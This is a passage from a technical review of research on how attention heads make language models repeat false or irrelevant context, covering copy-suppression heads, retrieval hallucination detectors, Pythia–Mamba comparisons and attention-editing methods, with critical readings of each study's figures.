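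Accuracy improved much less. The statement lowered the models' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on average, and switching off the shared heads recovered only 3.8 of those points. The dedicated masks removed nearly all entrainment but recovered even less accuracy, probably because they also damaged the models' ability to answer.

The base version of Gemma distorts the averages. Its accuracy fell from 61.5 to 7.8 per cent after the statement and hardly recovered under any mask, so something other than these heads must explain most of the drop. In the other five models, average accuracy was about 81 per cent without the statement, 71 per cent with it, and 76 per cent with the statement but the shared heads switched off. Switching off the heads therefore recovered nearly half of the loss in those models.

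### From supplied text to a model's own fabrications

In all these masking and zeroing experiments, the experimenters supplied the misleading text. Halawi and colleagues, Niu and colleagues, and Liu and Chu did not switch off heads while a model continued from a claim it had made up. Akarlar intervened on a model's own wrong answers, but replaced the whole residual stream, which does not isolate the effect of any one head.

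The closest test is Liu and Chu's, which put a model's own earlier answer before the same question. Accuracy fell in only two of the six models, from 80.8 to 53.2 per cent in the instruction-tuned Gemma and from 79.4 to 75.4 per cent in the base version of Llama. It rose slightly in the other four. Liu and Chu kept all heads switched on and did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that repeated a wrong answer to the same question would leave accuracy unchanged, so the test could not show whether one error leads to different ones.

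An experimenter could let a model write until it fabricates a fact, then have it continue with its entrainment heads switched on and again with them switched off. If the heads spread the error, switching them off should leave fewer later claims that build on it than switching off random heads does. The experiment would also need continuations from true claims, because a model may use the same heads to keep a correct name consistent throughout an answer.

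The results for planted statements may overstate the effect of a model's own fabrications. A model mostly writes tokens it gives a fairly high probability, so an invented engineer's name should be less unexpected than the claim that Japan is in Africa. If surprise explains why false statements had more influence, most fabrications should have little of that extra influence. If falsity explains it, a fabrication should have extra influence only when the model has some information that the claim is wrong, and it may have none about the obscure facts it is most likely to invent.

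## Attention heads that resist copying, and errors from reading the context too little

Some attention heads counteract entrainment. The best understood is in GPT-2 Small. It lowers a word's probability by attending to it, so extra attention from this head to a false word would make the model less likely to repeat it.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what this head does on ordinary web text. They call it L10H7, meaning head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. The head works in three steps.

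1. Earlier layers predict that a word already in the context will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
2. The head's query matches the key of the predicted word, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weight matrices fit this account. In a simplified setting, for 95.7 per cent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a position that predicts the token attends most strongly to that same token. For 84.7 per cent, attending to the token makes its own logit one of the ten that fall most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the".

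McDougall and colleagues conclude that copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of what the head does. To get this figure, they stripped the head down. At each position, they kept only what it read from the 5 per cent of context tokens that earlier layers predicted most strongly. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit, and they replaced everything else with an average. They then compared this stripped-down head with one whose whole output they had replaced with an average:

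share explained = 1 − D(stripped down) / D(averaged).

D is the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, averaged over OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that imitates GPT-2's training data. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If averaging the whole head gave a D of 0.100 and stripping the head down gave 0.0231, the share would be 76.9 per cent. This figure describes one head's direct effect on the output. It does not mean that the head prevents 76.9 per cent of copying, let alone of false statements.

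Copy suppression accounts for 82 per cent of the head's average benefit to the model's loss, but only 45 per cent of the changes in loss when gains and losses are not allowed to cancel out. Stripping down many other late heads in the same way also preserved more than half of their effect, so the test is fairly easy to pass.

None of the three steps depends on whether the word is true. If a passage correctly names Canberra and the earlier layers are about to repeat it, the head should make "Canberra" less likely too. On individual words, the head did harm almost as often as it helped. It helped on average, possibly by reducing overconfidence. Without its direct effect, GPT-2 went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

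Heads like this also complicate ablation. In one test, GPT-2 completes a sentence in which Mary gives a bottle of milk to somebody, and three heads copy the name "John" from earlier in the sentence. When the researchers switched off these three heads, later heads partly compensated for the loss. L10H7 and a second suppressing head, L11H10, accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation, because they no longer had a strong prediction to suppress. Switching off a copying head can therefore make it look less important than it is. Switching off all the late heads removes both copying and suppressing heads, which might be one reason Halawi and colleagues saw no benefit from doing so in GPT-NeoX.

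McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models, but they did not work out the mechanism in either.

### Recalling a fact or copying a falsehood

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested what these heads do when the context is false. Their prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" from its training or copy "Google". For each model, they used 10,000 such prompts about facts the model could complete correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 Small preferred the false answer in 96 per cent of cases and Pythia-6.9B in about 70 per cent.

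They converted each head's output at the last position into logits to find out which answer it favoured. In GPT-2, four heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favoured the false answer. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer and together supplied 70 per cent of the attention heads' support for it. Switching both off reduced the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent.

Both groups of heads attended mainly to the same word, "Google", so the attention weights alone would not have shown which heads were copying the falsehood and which were suppressing it. L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the logit of "Google" by about 1.1 each, more than any other head, and did not raise the logit of "Apple".

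Ortu and colleagues then multiplied by five the weight that these two heads gave to the false word. They did this after softmax, so the other weights stayed the same and the total could exceed 1. The extra attention to the false word raised the share of true answers from 4 to about 50 per cent. Changing three heads in Pythia raised it from 30 to about 50 per cent.

It is debatable whether "Apple" is the right answer after the instruction to redefine. Ortu and colleagues themselves call the true answer a mistake at one point.

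### Truth, or copying in general

The heads that favour true answers might detect falsehoods, or they might suppress any copied word. Every statement in these prompts was false, so the results fit both explanations. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between the two by putting the true answer in the first sentence. If the heads target falsehoods, strengthening them should then not make the true answer less likely.

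Multiplying the weights by five lowered GPT-2's rate of true answers to below 90 per cent, and multiplying them by ten lowered it to below 70 per cent. Pythia's rate also fell below 70 per cent at a factor of ten, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

The heads could still suppress false statements somewhat more than true ones. At a factor of five, GPT-2 repeated most of the true statements but at most about half of the false ones. However, the model's stored knowledge also supports the true answers, so they could survive the same amount of suppression. Testing the model on facts it does not know would remove this advantage.

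Campregher and colleagues also found that much of what looked like recall in GPT-2 may be copying from the subject of the prompt. In 62 per cent of its prompts, the subject contained the true answer, as "Honda Civic" contains "Honda". At a factor of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71 per cent of these prompts but to only 23 per cent of the others. In 45 per cent of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the planted one, so suppressing a falsehood helps only if something else in the model supports the true answer.

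The wording also affects how much GPT-2 copies. Campregher and colleagues rewrote some sentences as two, the first beginning with "Consider" and the subject, and the second beginning with "It".

| False statement | Sentence to complete | True answers, weights unchanged | Weights multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4% | 50% |
| Plain | "Consider" | 6% | 62% |
| "Consider" | Plain | 22% | 77% |
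| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29% |

The falsehood was most persistent when the second sentence repeated the form of the first. Induction heads would produce this pattern.

A head that copies on one subject may suppress copying on another. In Pythia, one head favoured the false answer in questions about places and the true one in questions about languages. Heads may also be less specialised in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

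### Wrong answers from true but irrelevant statements

Suppressing copied words would not stop a model from drawing a wrong conclusion from the context. Asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, Llama-3.1-8B answers "French". If the prompt first states that Honda produces the Honda Civic, the model answers "Japanese". The added statement is true and does not contain the word "Japanese".

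Cheng, Cao and colleagues propose in *Stochastic Parakeets, Peacocks, and Penguins* that the model combines a class of answer from the question, such as a language, with a cue from the context, such as Japan. They put statements of 39 kinds before about 27,600 questions, which gave 106 million prompts. In Llama, accuracy fell only from 47.2 to 43.1 per cent, but 38.3 per cent of the answers changed. Many of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another.

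The researchers then annotated 500 candidate answers that the statement had brought into the model's top three from outside its top ten. Of these, 84.4 per cent belonged to the right class, 81.6 per cent used a recognisable feature of the statement, and 71.0 per cent did both. This doesn't show that 71 per cent of errors arise this way, because the sample contains only answers that the statement strongly affected, and not all of them were the model's first choice.

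The order of events inside the network fits the proposal. When Cheng and colleagues converted Llama's residual stream into predictions after each layer, the prediction in one example was "languages" in the middle layers, "English" in most of the later ones and "Japanese" only at the end. Activation patching indicated that information from the statement reaches the last position from layer 17 onwards.

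To test the role of attention, they stopped the last position from attending to the statement in layers 17 and 24, using 1,000 prompts where the statement had determined the answer. This switched 465 answers to ones based on the question. In another 1,000 prompts, where the answer had come from the question, blocking attention to the question in the same layers switched 225 answers to ones based on the statement. Blocking attention in two random layers changed the probabilities much less.

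This is direct evidence that attention can carry a misleading cue into an answer. It covers whole layers, so it doesn't show which heads are responsible. An answer based on the question can also be wrong, so the 465 switches can't all be counted as corrections.

### What late layers need to copy a name

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a model copies a name exactly can depend on the words around it. Qwen3-8B-Base read short prompts, such as one saying that Orwell is the user's friend, and then had to give the name. The test used five kinds of prompt and 100 names, nearly all of famous people.

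He and colleagues first let only a block of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers read the name. Blocks in the first half of the 36 layers never produced it. In the second half, one group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end contributed most to producing it, and the best blocks of 12 came close to full success. Preventing the model from reading the name in either group also caused the most failures, so they describe the two groups as necessary and sufficient. However, they had left out the prompts that already failed when the other words could not attend to the name, so "sufficient" applies to the easier cases.

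In another test, the last position could attend to the name in every layer, but the words between the name and the last position could not. Almost half of the answers then identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two kinds of prompt, the model often gave a wrong name or none, and its late layers attended much less to the right name. When the researchers restored that attention, nearly all the answers again identified the right person. Letting the words in between attend to the name in just two early layers also helped considerably.

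The words in between mostly did not store the name, since almost every answer was wrong when the last position could read those words but not the name. Adding a true description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", led to more correct answers, while a false description did not. But "a human", though also true, helped no more than a false description, so a strong association between the description and the name seems to matter more than truth alone.

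The same method could block attention to a fabricated name, though the results might differ from those for famous names. A model can link "Orwell" to "George" using what it learned about the writer in training, but it learned nothing there about an engineer it has just invented.

### Hallucination from using a document too little

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model can still contradict the documents or add claims they do not support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "hallucination" for these errors when the documents are accurate and relevant. In these cases, copying from the context would usually have given a better answer.

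Sun and colleagues examined Llama-2-7B-Chat on RAGTruth, whose annotations mark unsupported text. They calculated two scores for each generated token.

- The **external context score** starts with the 10 per cent of document tokens to which a head attends most. It averages their vectors from the model's last layer and measures how similar the result is to the generated token's vector.
- The **parametric knowledge score** converts the residual stream into word probabilities before and after a feed-forward network. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two shows how much that network changed the prediction.

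Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The gap tended to be larger in heads whose weights are suited to copying (a correlation of 0.41). Feed-forward networks in late layers changed the predictions more in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that hallucinations occur when the model uses too little of the document and adds too much of its stored knowledge.

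The figure of 1,006 heads is less informative than it looks, because the context score compares what a head attends to with what the model writes, and unsupported text should resemble the document less regardless of where the heads attend. The scores for all the heads also use the same last-layer vectors, so one change in the output could lower nearly all of them together. Sun and colleagues attribute hallucination more to the model losing what the copying heads had retrieved than to those heads failing to attend to the document. Reading the context too little is therefore only part of the problem, and the rest might not be detectable from attention weights alone.

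The researchers also added noise to the attention scores of the copying heads or amplified the late feed-forward networks, and measured how much less probable the truthful responses became. Both changes reduced that probability more than the same changes to other components did. Truthful responses therefore depend on the copying heads, but the test does not show that weak copying caused the hallucinations in the dataset.

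ReDeEP detects hallucinations by subtracting a weighted sum of context scores from a weighted sum of knowledge scores. The table gives the AUROC for the better of its two versions and for the best competing method. Dolly is a second set of tasks with accurate documents.

| Model | RAGTruth: best competitor | ReDeEP | Dolly: best competitor | ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.795 |
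| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.824 | 0.721 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.704 | 0.735 |

ReDeEP led in every comparison, though only by 0.015 to 0.043 on RAGTruth. The comparison also favours it slightly because the better of its two versions was chosen after scoring. The scores support using the two measures together as a warning sign, which can work even if neither is a cause.

A companion method, AARF, acts when this detector reports a high risk. It multiplies the copying heads' output by a number above 1 and the late feed-forward networks' output by a number below 1. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the originals and judged that AARF reduced hallucination to some extent. Because AARF changes both components at once, the comparison can't show how much the stronger copying contributed.

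### When less attention to the context helps

AARF strengthens copying and the intervention by Ortu and colleagues suppresses it, yet both made answers more truthful because they were tested on different kinds of context. In the "Redefine" prompts, every statement was false and the model always knew the true answer, so ignoring the context could only help. The documents in the ReDeEP tests were all meant to be accurate, so relying on them was nearly always right.

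In most uses, neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge is always right. Suppose a document and the model disagree on 100 questions, and the document is right on 80, the model on 15 and neither on 5. If weakening the copying heads makes the model switch from the document's answer to its own on 20 of these questions at random, it loses 16 correct answers and gains 3 on average. If the document were right on 15 and the model on 80, the same change would gain 16 and lose 3. Weakening these heads therefore helps only where the model's own answers are more reliable than the context.

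A model's own fabrications are a harder case because the model may have no better answer stored, as with the obscure questions Sadi and colleagues used. If it attends less to an invented name, it may just invent another.

When the prompt includes a document, the context contains both that accurate source and whatever the model has invented so far. AARF multiplies a head's whole output, including anything the head has read from an invented sentence. Strengthening heads such as L10H7 would suppress words from the document along with the fabricated ones. Because the document's positions in the prompt are known, the software could raise attention to those positions alone, as AttnReal does with image tokens.

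## Models with different or edited attention

When researchers switch off an attention head, the rest of the network was still trained to work with it. Comparing transformers with attention-free models trained on the same data is a more thorough test.

### Memory of a fixed size

Mamba is a state-space model, a network that reads a text token by token and carries what it has read in a state, a list of numbers whose length never changes. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, give the basic equations for position t as

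hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ and yₜ = Chₜ,

where xₜ is the input, hₜ the state and yₜ the output. The matrix A settles how much of the old state survives, B what the new token adds, and C what the layer reads out. In Mamba, B and C depend on the input, so the network can learn to store a name and nearly ignore a comma.

Suppose the state is a single number and A is 0.9. After 30 more tokens, about 4 per cent of what "Sydney" added is left, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. If A were 0.99, about 74 per cent would be left. A transformer keeps a separate key and value for "Sydney" and can give it a high weight at any distance. In Mamba, "Sydney" shares the state with the rest of the text and has no attention weight. Comparing the two designs can therefore show how much a falsehood influences the output, but not whether attention gives it extra weight.

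### Planted falsehoods in Pythia and Mamba

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi and colleagues replaced wrong facts in finished answers and also compared five Pythia transformers, with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with Mamba models of similar size. Both families learned from the same text collection, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer.

The test covers 111 facts. About half are capital cities, and the rest concern currencies, chemical symbols, authors, painters and planets. Each fact has a true answer and a plausible false one, such as Canberra and Sydney. Every model answered nine versions of each question:

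- one without any text, which shows what the model already knew;
- six with a text that contains the false statement as its first, middle or last item, in a 9-line or a 31-line version;
- two with the true statement in the middle of a 9-line or a 31-line text.

The other lines are unrelated truths, such as that cows produce milk. Each of the 111 facts has six false versions, which makes 666 items per model. A program counted an answer as repeating the falsehood if it contained the planted name and not the true one.

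| Pair (Pythia and Mamba) | Falsehood repeated, of 666: Pythia | Mamba | Facts both knew, 31-line texts: Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M and 370M | 646 | 427 | 80 of 87 | 28 of 87 |
| 1B and 790M | 653 | 542 | 73 of 78 | 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B and 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 235 of 243 | 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B and 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 264 of 279 | 210 of 279 |

The table leaves out the smallest pair because both models often failed to repeat the planted line even when it was true and they had no other source for the answer. In the other four pairs, Pythia repeated the falsehood more often than Mamba. At 2.8 billion parameters, the rates were 98 per cent for Pythia and 85 per cent for Mamba, and on facts both models knew, they were 95 and 75 per cent. When Mamba-2.8B did not repeat the falsehood, it usually gave the true answer. Four newer transformers from the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families repeated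 the falsehood in at least 98.8 per cent of the 31-line texts.

Sadi and colleagues report a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the largest pair. That overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats the 666 items as independent although they come from only 111 facts. The agreement between four pairs is more convincing.

The researchers also asked the two largest models 200 SimpleQA questions without any accompanying text. Each model answered three correctly, and both answered the same 182 wrong. Sadi and colleagues conclude that removing attention leaves failures of recall unchanged, but both models scored so close to zero that a difference could hardly have appeared. On the 111 easier facts, the Mamba model recalled more in every pair, by 103 to 95 in the largest pair and by 97 to 27 in the pair of Mamba-790M and Pythia-1B. Some of this difference may reflect how well each model handled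 a question with no examples.

This also weakens the control for prior knowledge. The comparison was restricted to facts that both models had learned, but they may not have learned them equally well. If Mamba had learned them more firmly, that alone could make it more resistant to the falsehood.

### Weak reading or resistance to falsehood

Mamba might also repeat fewer falsehoods because it cannot retrieve the planted line. Sadi and colleagues tested this with true statements of facts outside a model's existing knowledge. In 31-line texts, Mamba-790M gave the planted answer in 14 of 14 cases and Mamba-2.8B in 7 of 8. Mamba-370M gave it in only 43 of 57, compared with 68 of 70 for its paired model, Pythia-410M, so weaker retrieval probably explains part of the difference in repeated falsehoods between those two.

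The control rules out the possibility that the larger models completely failed to read the planted line. But they may have picked up only a weak signal from it, which could be enough when a model has no other answer and too little when it has a strong one. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude this.

Several of the results fit the idea that Mamba's memory of earlier text fades. Mamba-2.8B repeated the falsehood in 93.7 per cent of the 9-line texts and 76.3 per cent of the 31-line ones. In the longer texts, the rate was 86.5 per cent when the falsehood came last and 63.1 per cent when it was in the middle. But a simple fading memory doesn't explain why the rate rose again, to 79.3 per cent, when the falsehood came first. Pythia-2.8B stayed above 93 per cent at every position. The rate also depended on the kind of fact. Across the four pairs, Mamba repeated false capitals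 in 67 per cent of the longer texts but false authors in only 35 per cent. The names of famous authors are closely tied to their books in ordinary writing, so the models' memory of them may be stronger.

Mamba could behave this way without recognising falsehoods. If its context only weakly influences its output, a true statement that corrects an error it had learned would also have less effect. An experimenter could check this by adding true statements about common misconceptions to the context and seeing which architecture still gives the wrong answer.

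The gap also depends on the test. In a pilot with 24 facts and only 9-line texts, both 2.8-billion-parameter models repeated the falsehood every time. The final version added longer texts and less familiar facts, a reasonable way to keep both models from scoring at the maximum. Even then, the largest pair of models differed by only six percentage points in the 9-line texts.

Mamba's resistance to repetition also does not grow steadily with size. In order of size, from 370 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the models' rates of repetition in longer texts were 51, 71, 29 and 76 per cent. Only one model was trained at each size, so it is unclear whether Mamba-1.4B's low rate comes from its design or from chance in training. The two families also differ in training settings and in other parts of their layers, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to attention alone. All the models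 are base models with at most about 3 billion parameters, and the difference may not hold in chat models.

### Obeying the prompt

The biggest difficulty is that the prompt told the models to "answer using ONLY what the text says", and the question began with "According to the text". The prompt also included two worked examples that did this with invented facts. If the text says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the correct response to this prompt is "Sydney", and "Canberra" is a hallucination relative to the text. Mamba produced more hallucinations of this kind.

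Pythia's higher rate is therefore partly due to compliance with the task. It shows that a false line can strongly influence the answer when the task calls for using it, but it doesn't show that the model would adopt the same falsehood when asked a plain question.

Following instructions does not explain every influence of this kind. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that text contradicting a model's knowledge lowered performance even when the task required only that knowledge and the model was told so. The effect was smaller when the text was less plausible. A comparison of Pythia and Mamba would show more about attention if both were given the same planted statements and told to ignore the text. If Pythia still repeated more falsehoods than Mamba, following instructions could not be the reason.

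### Other recurrent models and hybrids

Recurrent models, such as Mamba, carry a state forward. Huang and colleagues compared recurrent models, transformers and hybrids of the two on 20 hallucination tasks, and found that no type hallucinated more than the others overall. On one task, MemoTrap, the difference between model types was the opposite of what Sadi and colleagues found. MemoTrap asks a model to complete a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, so relying on memory gives the wrong answer.

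| Transformer | Score on MemoTrap | Recurrent or hybrid model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 38.9 | FalconMamba | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 42.7 | RecurrentGemma, 2B | 53.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 34.4 | RecurrentGemma, 9B | 43.4 |

On MemoTrap, the models with little or no attention followed the context more and their memory less. Distance may explain part of the disagreement, because a proverb prompt is short, whereas a planted line can be 30 lines from the question, and Mamba followed planted lines most often when they came last. Huang and colleagues also could not match the models' training data. The older Pythia and Mamba models did not show the contrast, which the researchers attribute to their training on far fewer tokens. An unusual ending to a proverb is also not a false statement, so the task measures how closely a model follows the context more than its susceptibility to falsehood.

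Hybrid models could show what attention does in a network that also has another way to carry context. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested two in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. Hymba runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer, while Zamba2 puts an attention layer after every six layers of Mamba2, a later version of Mamba. They also tested Mamba, Mamba2 and three transformers, all with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

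Each model was given up to 32 examples with answers before a new question. When none or only a quarter of the answers were correct, adding more examples lowered accuracy in every architecture, so false text can mislead even a model without attention. In another test, the labels were consistently wrong; for example, "non-hate" always replaced "hate". All the models learned the false rule to some degree, and the transformers improved most as the number of examples grew.

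The researchers used function vectors to see which parts of the hybrids mattered. A function vector is a head's average output at the end of prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the vector when a prompt has no examples can lead the model to perform the task. In both hybrids, adding vectors from the attention heads improved factual recall much more than adding vectors from the Mamba heads.

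This suggests that models pick up a task from examples mainly through attention, but the experiment did not test whether the same heads pass on false labels. The vectors had much less effect on classification tasks, the only tasks the researchers tested with a consistent false rule. The models also differed in their training data.

Sadi and colleagues call hybrids, which combine attention and Mamba layers, the obvious next models to test with their planted false statements. An experimenter could block only the attention layers from accessing a false statement, so that the Mamba layers could still carry it forward. If the statement then lost its influence, attention would be responsible for passing it on.

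### Subtracting one attention map from another

Another approach keeps attention but changes how it calculates the weights. *Differential Transformer* (2024) starts from the observation that ordinary attention spreads much of its weight over irrelevant text. Its heads calculate two sets of weights and subtract one from the other:

output = [softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d)]V.

The network learns λ, whose initial value is 0.2 in the first layer and closer to 0.8 in later ones. Suppose the first set gives "Canberra" a weight of 0.40 and each of ten irrelevant tokens 0.06, while the second gives "Canberra" 0.10 and each of the others 0.09. If λ is 0.6, subtracting λ times the second set from the first leaves "Canberra" with 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 and each irrelevant token with 0.06 − 0.054 = 0.006. The resulting weights are no longer shares, since they add up to 0.4 here rather than 1, and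 individual weights can be negative.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common. If the text also contained the claim that Sydney is the capital, "Sydney" would be just as relevant to the question as "Canberra", and the subtraction could leave both.

For the hallucination tests, the researchers trained an ordinary transformer and a differential transformer, each with about 3 billion parameters, in the same way. They then used GPT-4o to judge 100 outputs per dataset.

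| Task | Dataset | Accurate outputs: ordinary transformer | Differential transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | XSum | 44% | 53% |
| Summaries | CNN/DM | 32% | 41% |
| Summaries | MultiNews | 42% | 61% |
| Questions about a text | Qasper | 28% | 39% |
| Questions about a text | HotpotQA | 36% | 46% |
| Questions about a text | 2WikiMQA | 29% | 36% |

With 100 outputs, a difference of nine points could be due to chance, but the differential model did better on all six datasets, by 11 points on average. According to the paper, the inputs contained correct facts, so these tests measure departures from an accurate source, not how the models handle false text.

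In one retrieval test, the context listed "magic numbers" for several cities, and the model had to give the numbers for two of them. With six cities in the list, the ordinary transformer was right 55 per cent of the time and the differential transformer 85 per cent. The other cities' entries were distractors with the same form as the answer. They were irrelevant to the question, but none contradicted the right answer.

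The differential transformer may hallucinate less because it attends better to the source, as the researchers suggest. They cite OPERA for the claim that misplaced attention causes such errors, but OPERA's results do not establish this. The differential transformer is also a better language model in general. At 1.4 billion parameters, its loss was lower than an ordinary transformer's both on tokens that complete a phrase already in the context (0.880 against 0.898) and on all other tokens (3.247 against 3.272). Some of the fall in hallucination could therefore come from greater overall ability. Comparing the differential transformer with a slightly larger ordinary transformer that has the same loss would help to separate the two explanations.

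*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) analysed a newly trained version of the design because the original weights were not public at the time. It also found that the design needs considerably more computation and memory in practice than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters.

### Editing attention while a model writes

GAME, the method in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, changes the attention of a trained model. It builds on the lookback ratio, which compares a head's average weight on the prompt with its average weight on the model's own output.

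1. The model writes the next eight tokens, and a classifier scores them from the lookback ratios of all heads. A high score means that the text is probably supported by the source.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the program calculates its gradient for each head, which shows whether a higher lookback ratio in that head would raise or lower the score.
3. The model writes the eight tokens again with altered attention. The program adds η · Δ · bᵢ to the attention score of token i before softmax. Δ is 1, −1 or 0 depending on the gradient, bᵢ is 1/i, and η sets the strength.
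4. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the program keeps the one with the highest score.

| Test | Llama 2 7B: unedited | With GAME | Phi-3-mini: unedited | With GAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries | 49.0% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 52.3% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 21.4% | 23.2% | 20.3% | 22.5% |
| NQ-Open questions | 71.2% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| TriviaQA questions | 83.8% | 86.8% | 80.3% | 82.3% |

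The figures for summaries are the percentage that GPT-4o judged free of hallucinations, and those for questions are the percentage of correct answers. Only Llama 2 on XSum shows a large gain, and the other gains are about two to three percentage points. Raising attention in every head, regardless of the gradient, brought Llama 2 to 53.9 per cent on XSum, so about half of its gain there required no information about individual heads.

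The formula also makes it doubtful that GAME works by directing attention to the whole document. With η and Δ both at 1, the first token's score rises by 1, which multiplies its weight by about 2.7 before softmax normalises the weights. The hundredth token's score rises by only 0.01, which has almost no effect, so the edit acts mainly on the first few tokens of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues raised every prompt token's score equally, the result on XSum was only 54.3 per cent.

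GAME did about as well as the older method of Chuang and colleagues, which only selects among continuations. That method scored 58.3 per cent on XSum and 74.2 per cent on NQ-Open. GAME's clearer advantage is speed, since it takes 2.7 seconds per summary while the older method takes 18.9. GAME also generates new attempts and uses the classifier to choose among them, so some of its benefit may come from selection. Testing random edits of the same size would show how much of the benefit depends on the direction of GAME's edits.

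The summarization tests used ordinary news articles, and the NQ-Open prompts contained one relevant document between two irrelevant ones. As in the tests of the differential transformer, the researchers did not deliberately insert any false statements. GAME can reduce attention to the model's own output, including invented text, but the researchers did not measure the effect on true and invented text separately.

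### Rewriting the context before answering

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, attribute the model's errors to ordinary attention, which gives some weight to a large part of the context, including irrelevant text. In their method, the model first rewrites the prompt without the parts that might mislead it, then answers from the rewritten version alone. Despite its name, System 2 Attention does not alter any attention weights. Cheng and colleagues similarly filtered a wrong draft before solving a problem.

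One of their tests did contain false text. The researchers took 200 trivia questions and added a comment in which the user hesitantly suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or rejected the right one. For example, the user asked which actor plays in the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp, when the answer is Keanu Reeves. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

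| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's comment | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| Rewritten context added, original kept | 74.5% |
| Rewritten context only | 80.3% |
| Question without any comment | 82.0% |

Rewriting recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The instruction alone helped much less, and accuracy was still only 38 per cent when the user had suggested a wrong answer. Correct suggestions raised accuracy above the level without a comment, so the model drew on the user's suggestion whether it was right or wrong. Because the instruction in the rewriting prompt is to remove opinions rather than falsehoods, the method also loses the benefit of correct suggestions and might well keep a false statement that the user presents as fact.

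The other relevant test used sentences that were irrelevant but not false. In a problem about how much candy Mary has, the added sentence said that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. When the distracting sentences were on the same topic as the problem, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 per cent.

Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude that attention must exclude misleading text completely, because accuracy fell when the original prompt stayed in the context. The drop is good evidence that the user's comment still had some influence, although the longer prompt, which contained two versions of the same question, could also have contributed.

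Their success also suggests that attention is not the only cause. During the rewriting step, the same model reads the misleading comment with the same attention heads and usually leaves it out, so whether the comment misleads the model depends on the task as well as the architecture. But the rewriting happens before the model starts answering, so it cannot remove anything the model invents in its answer.
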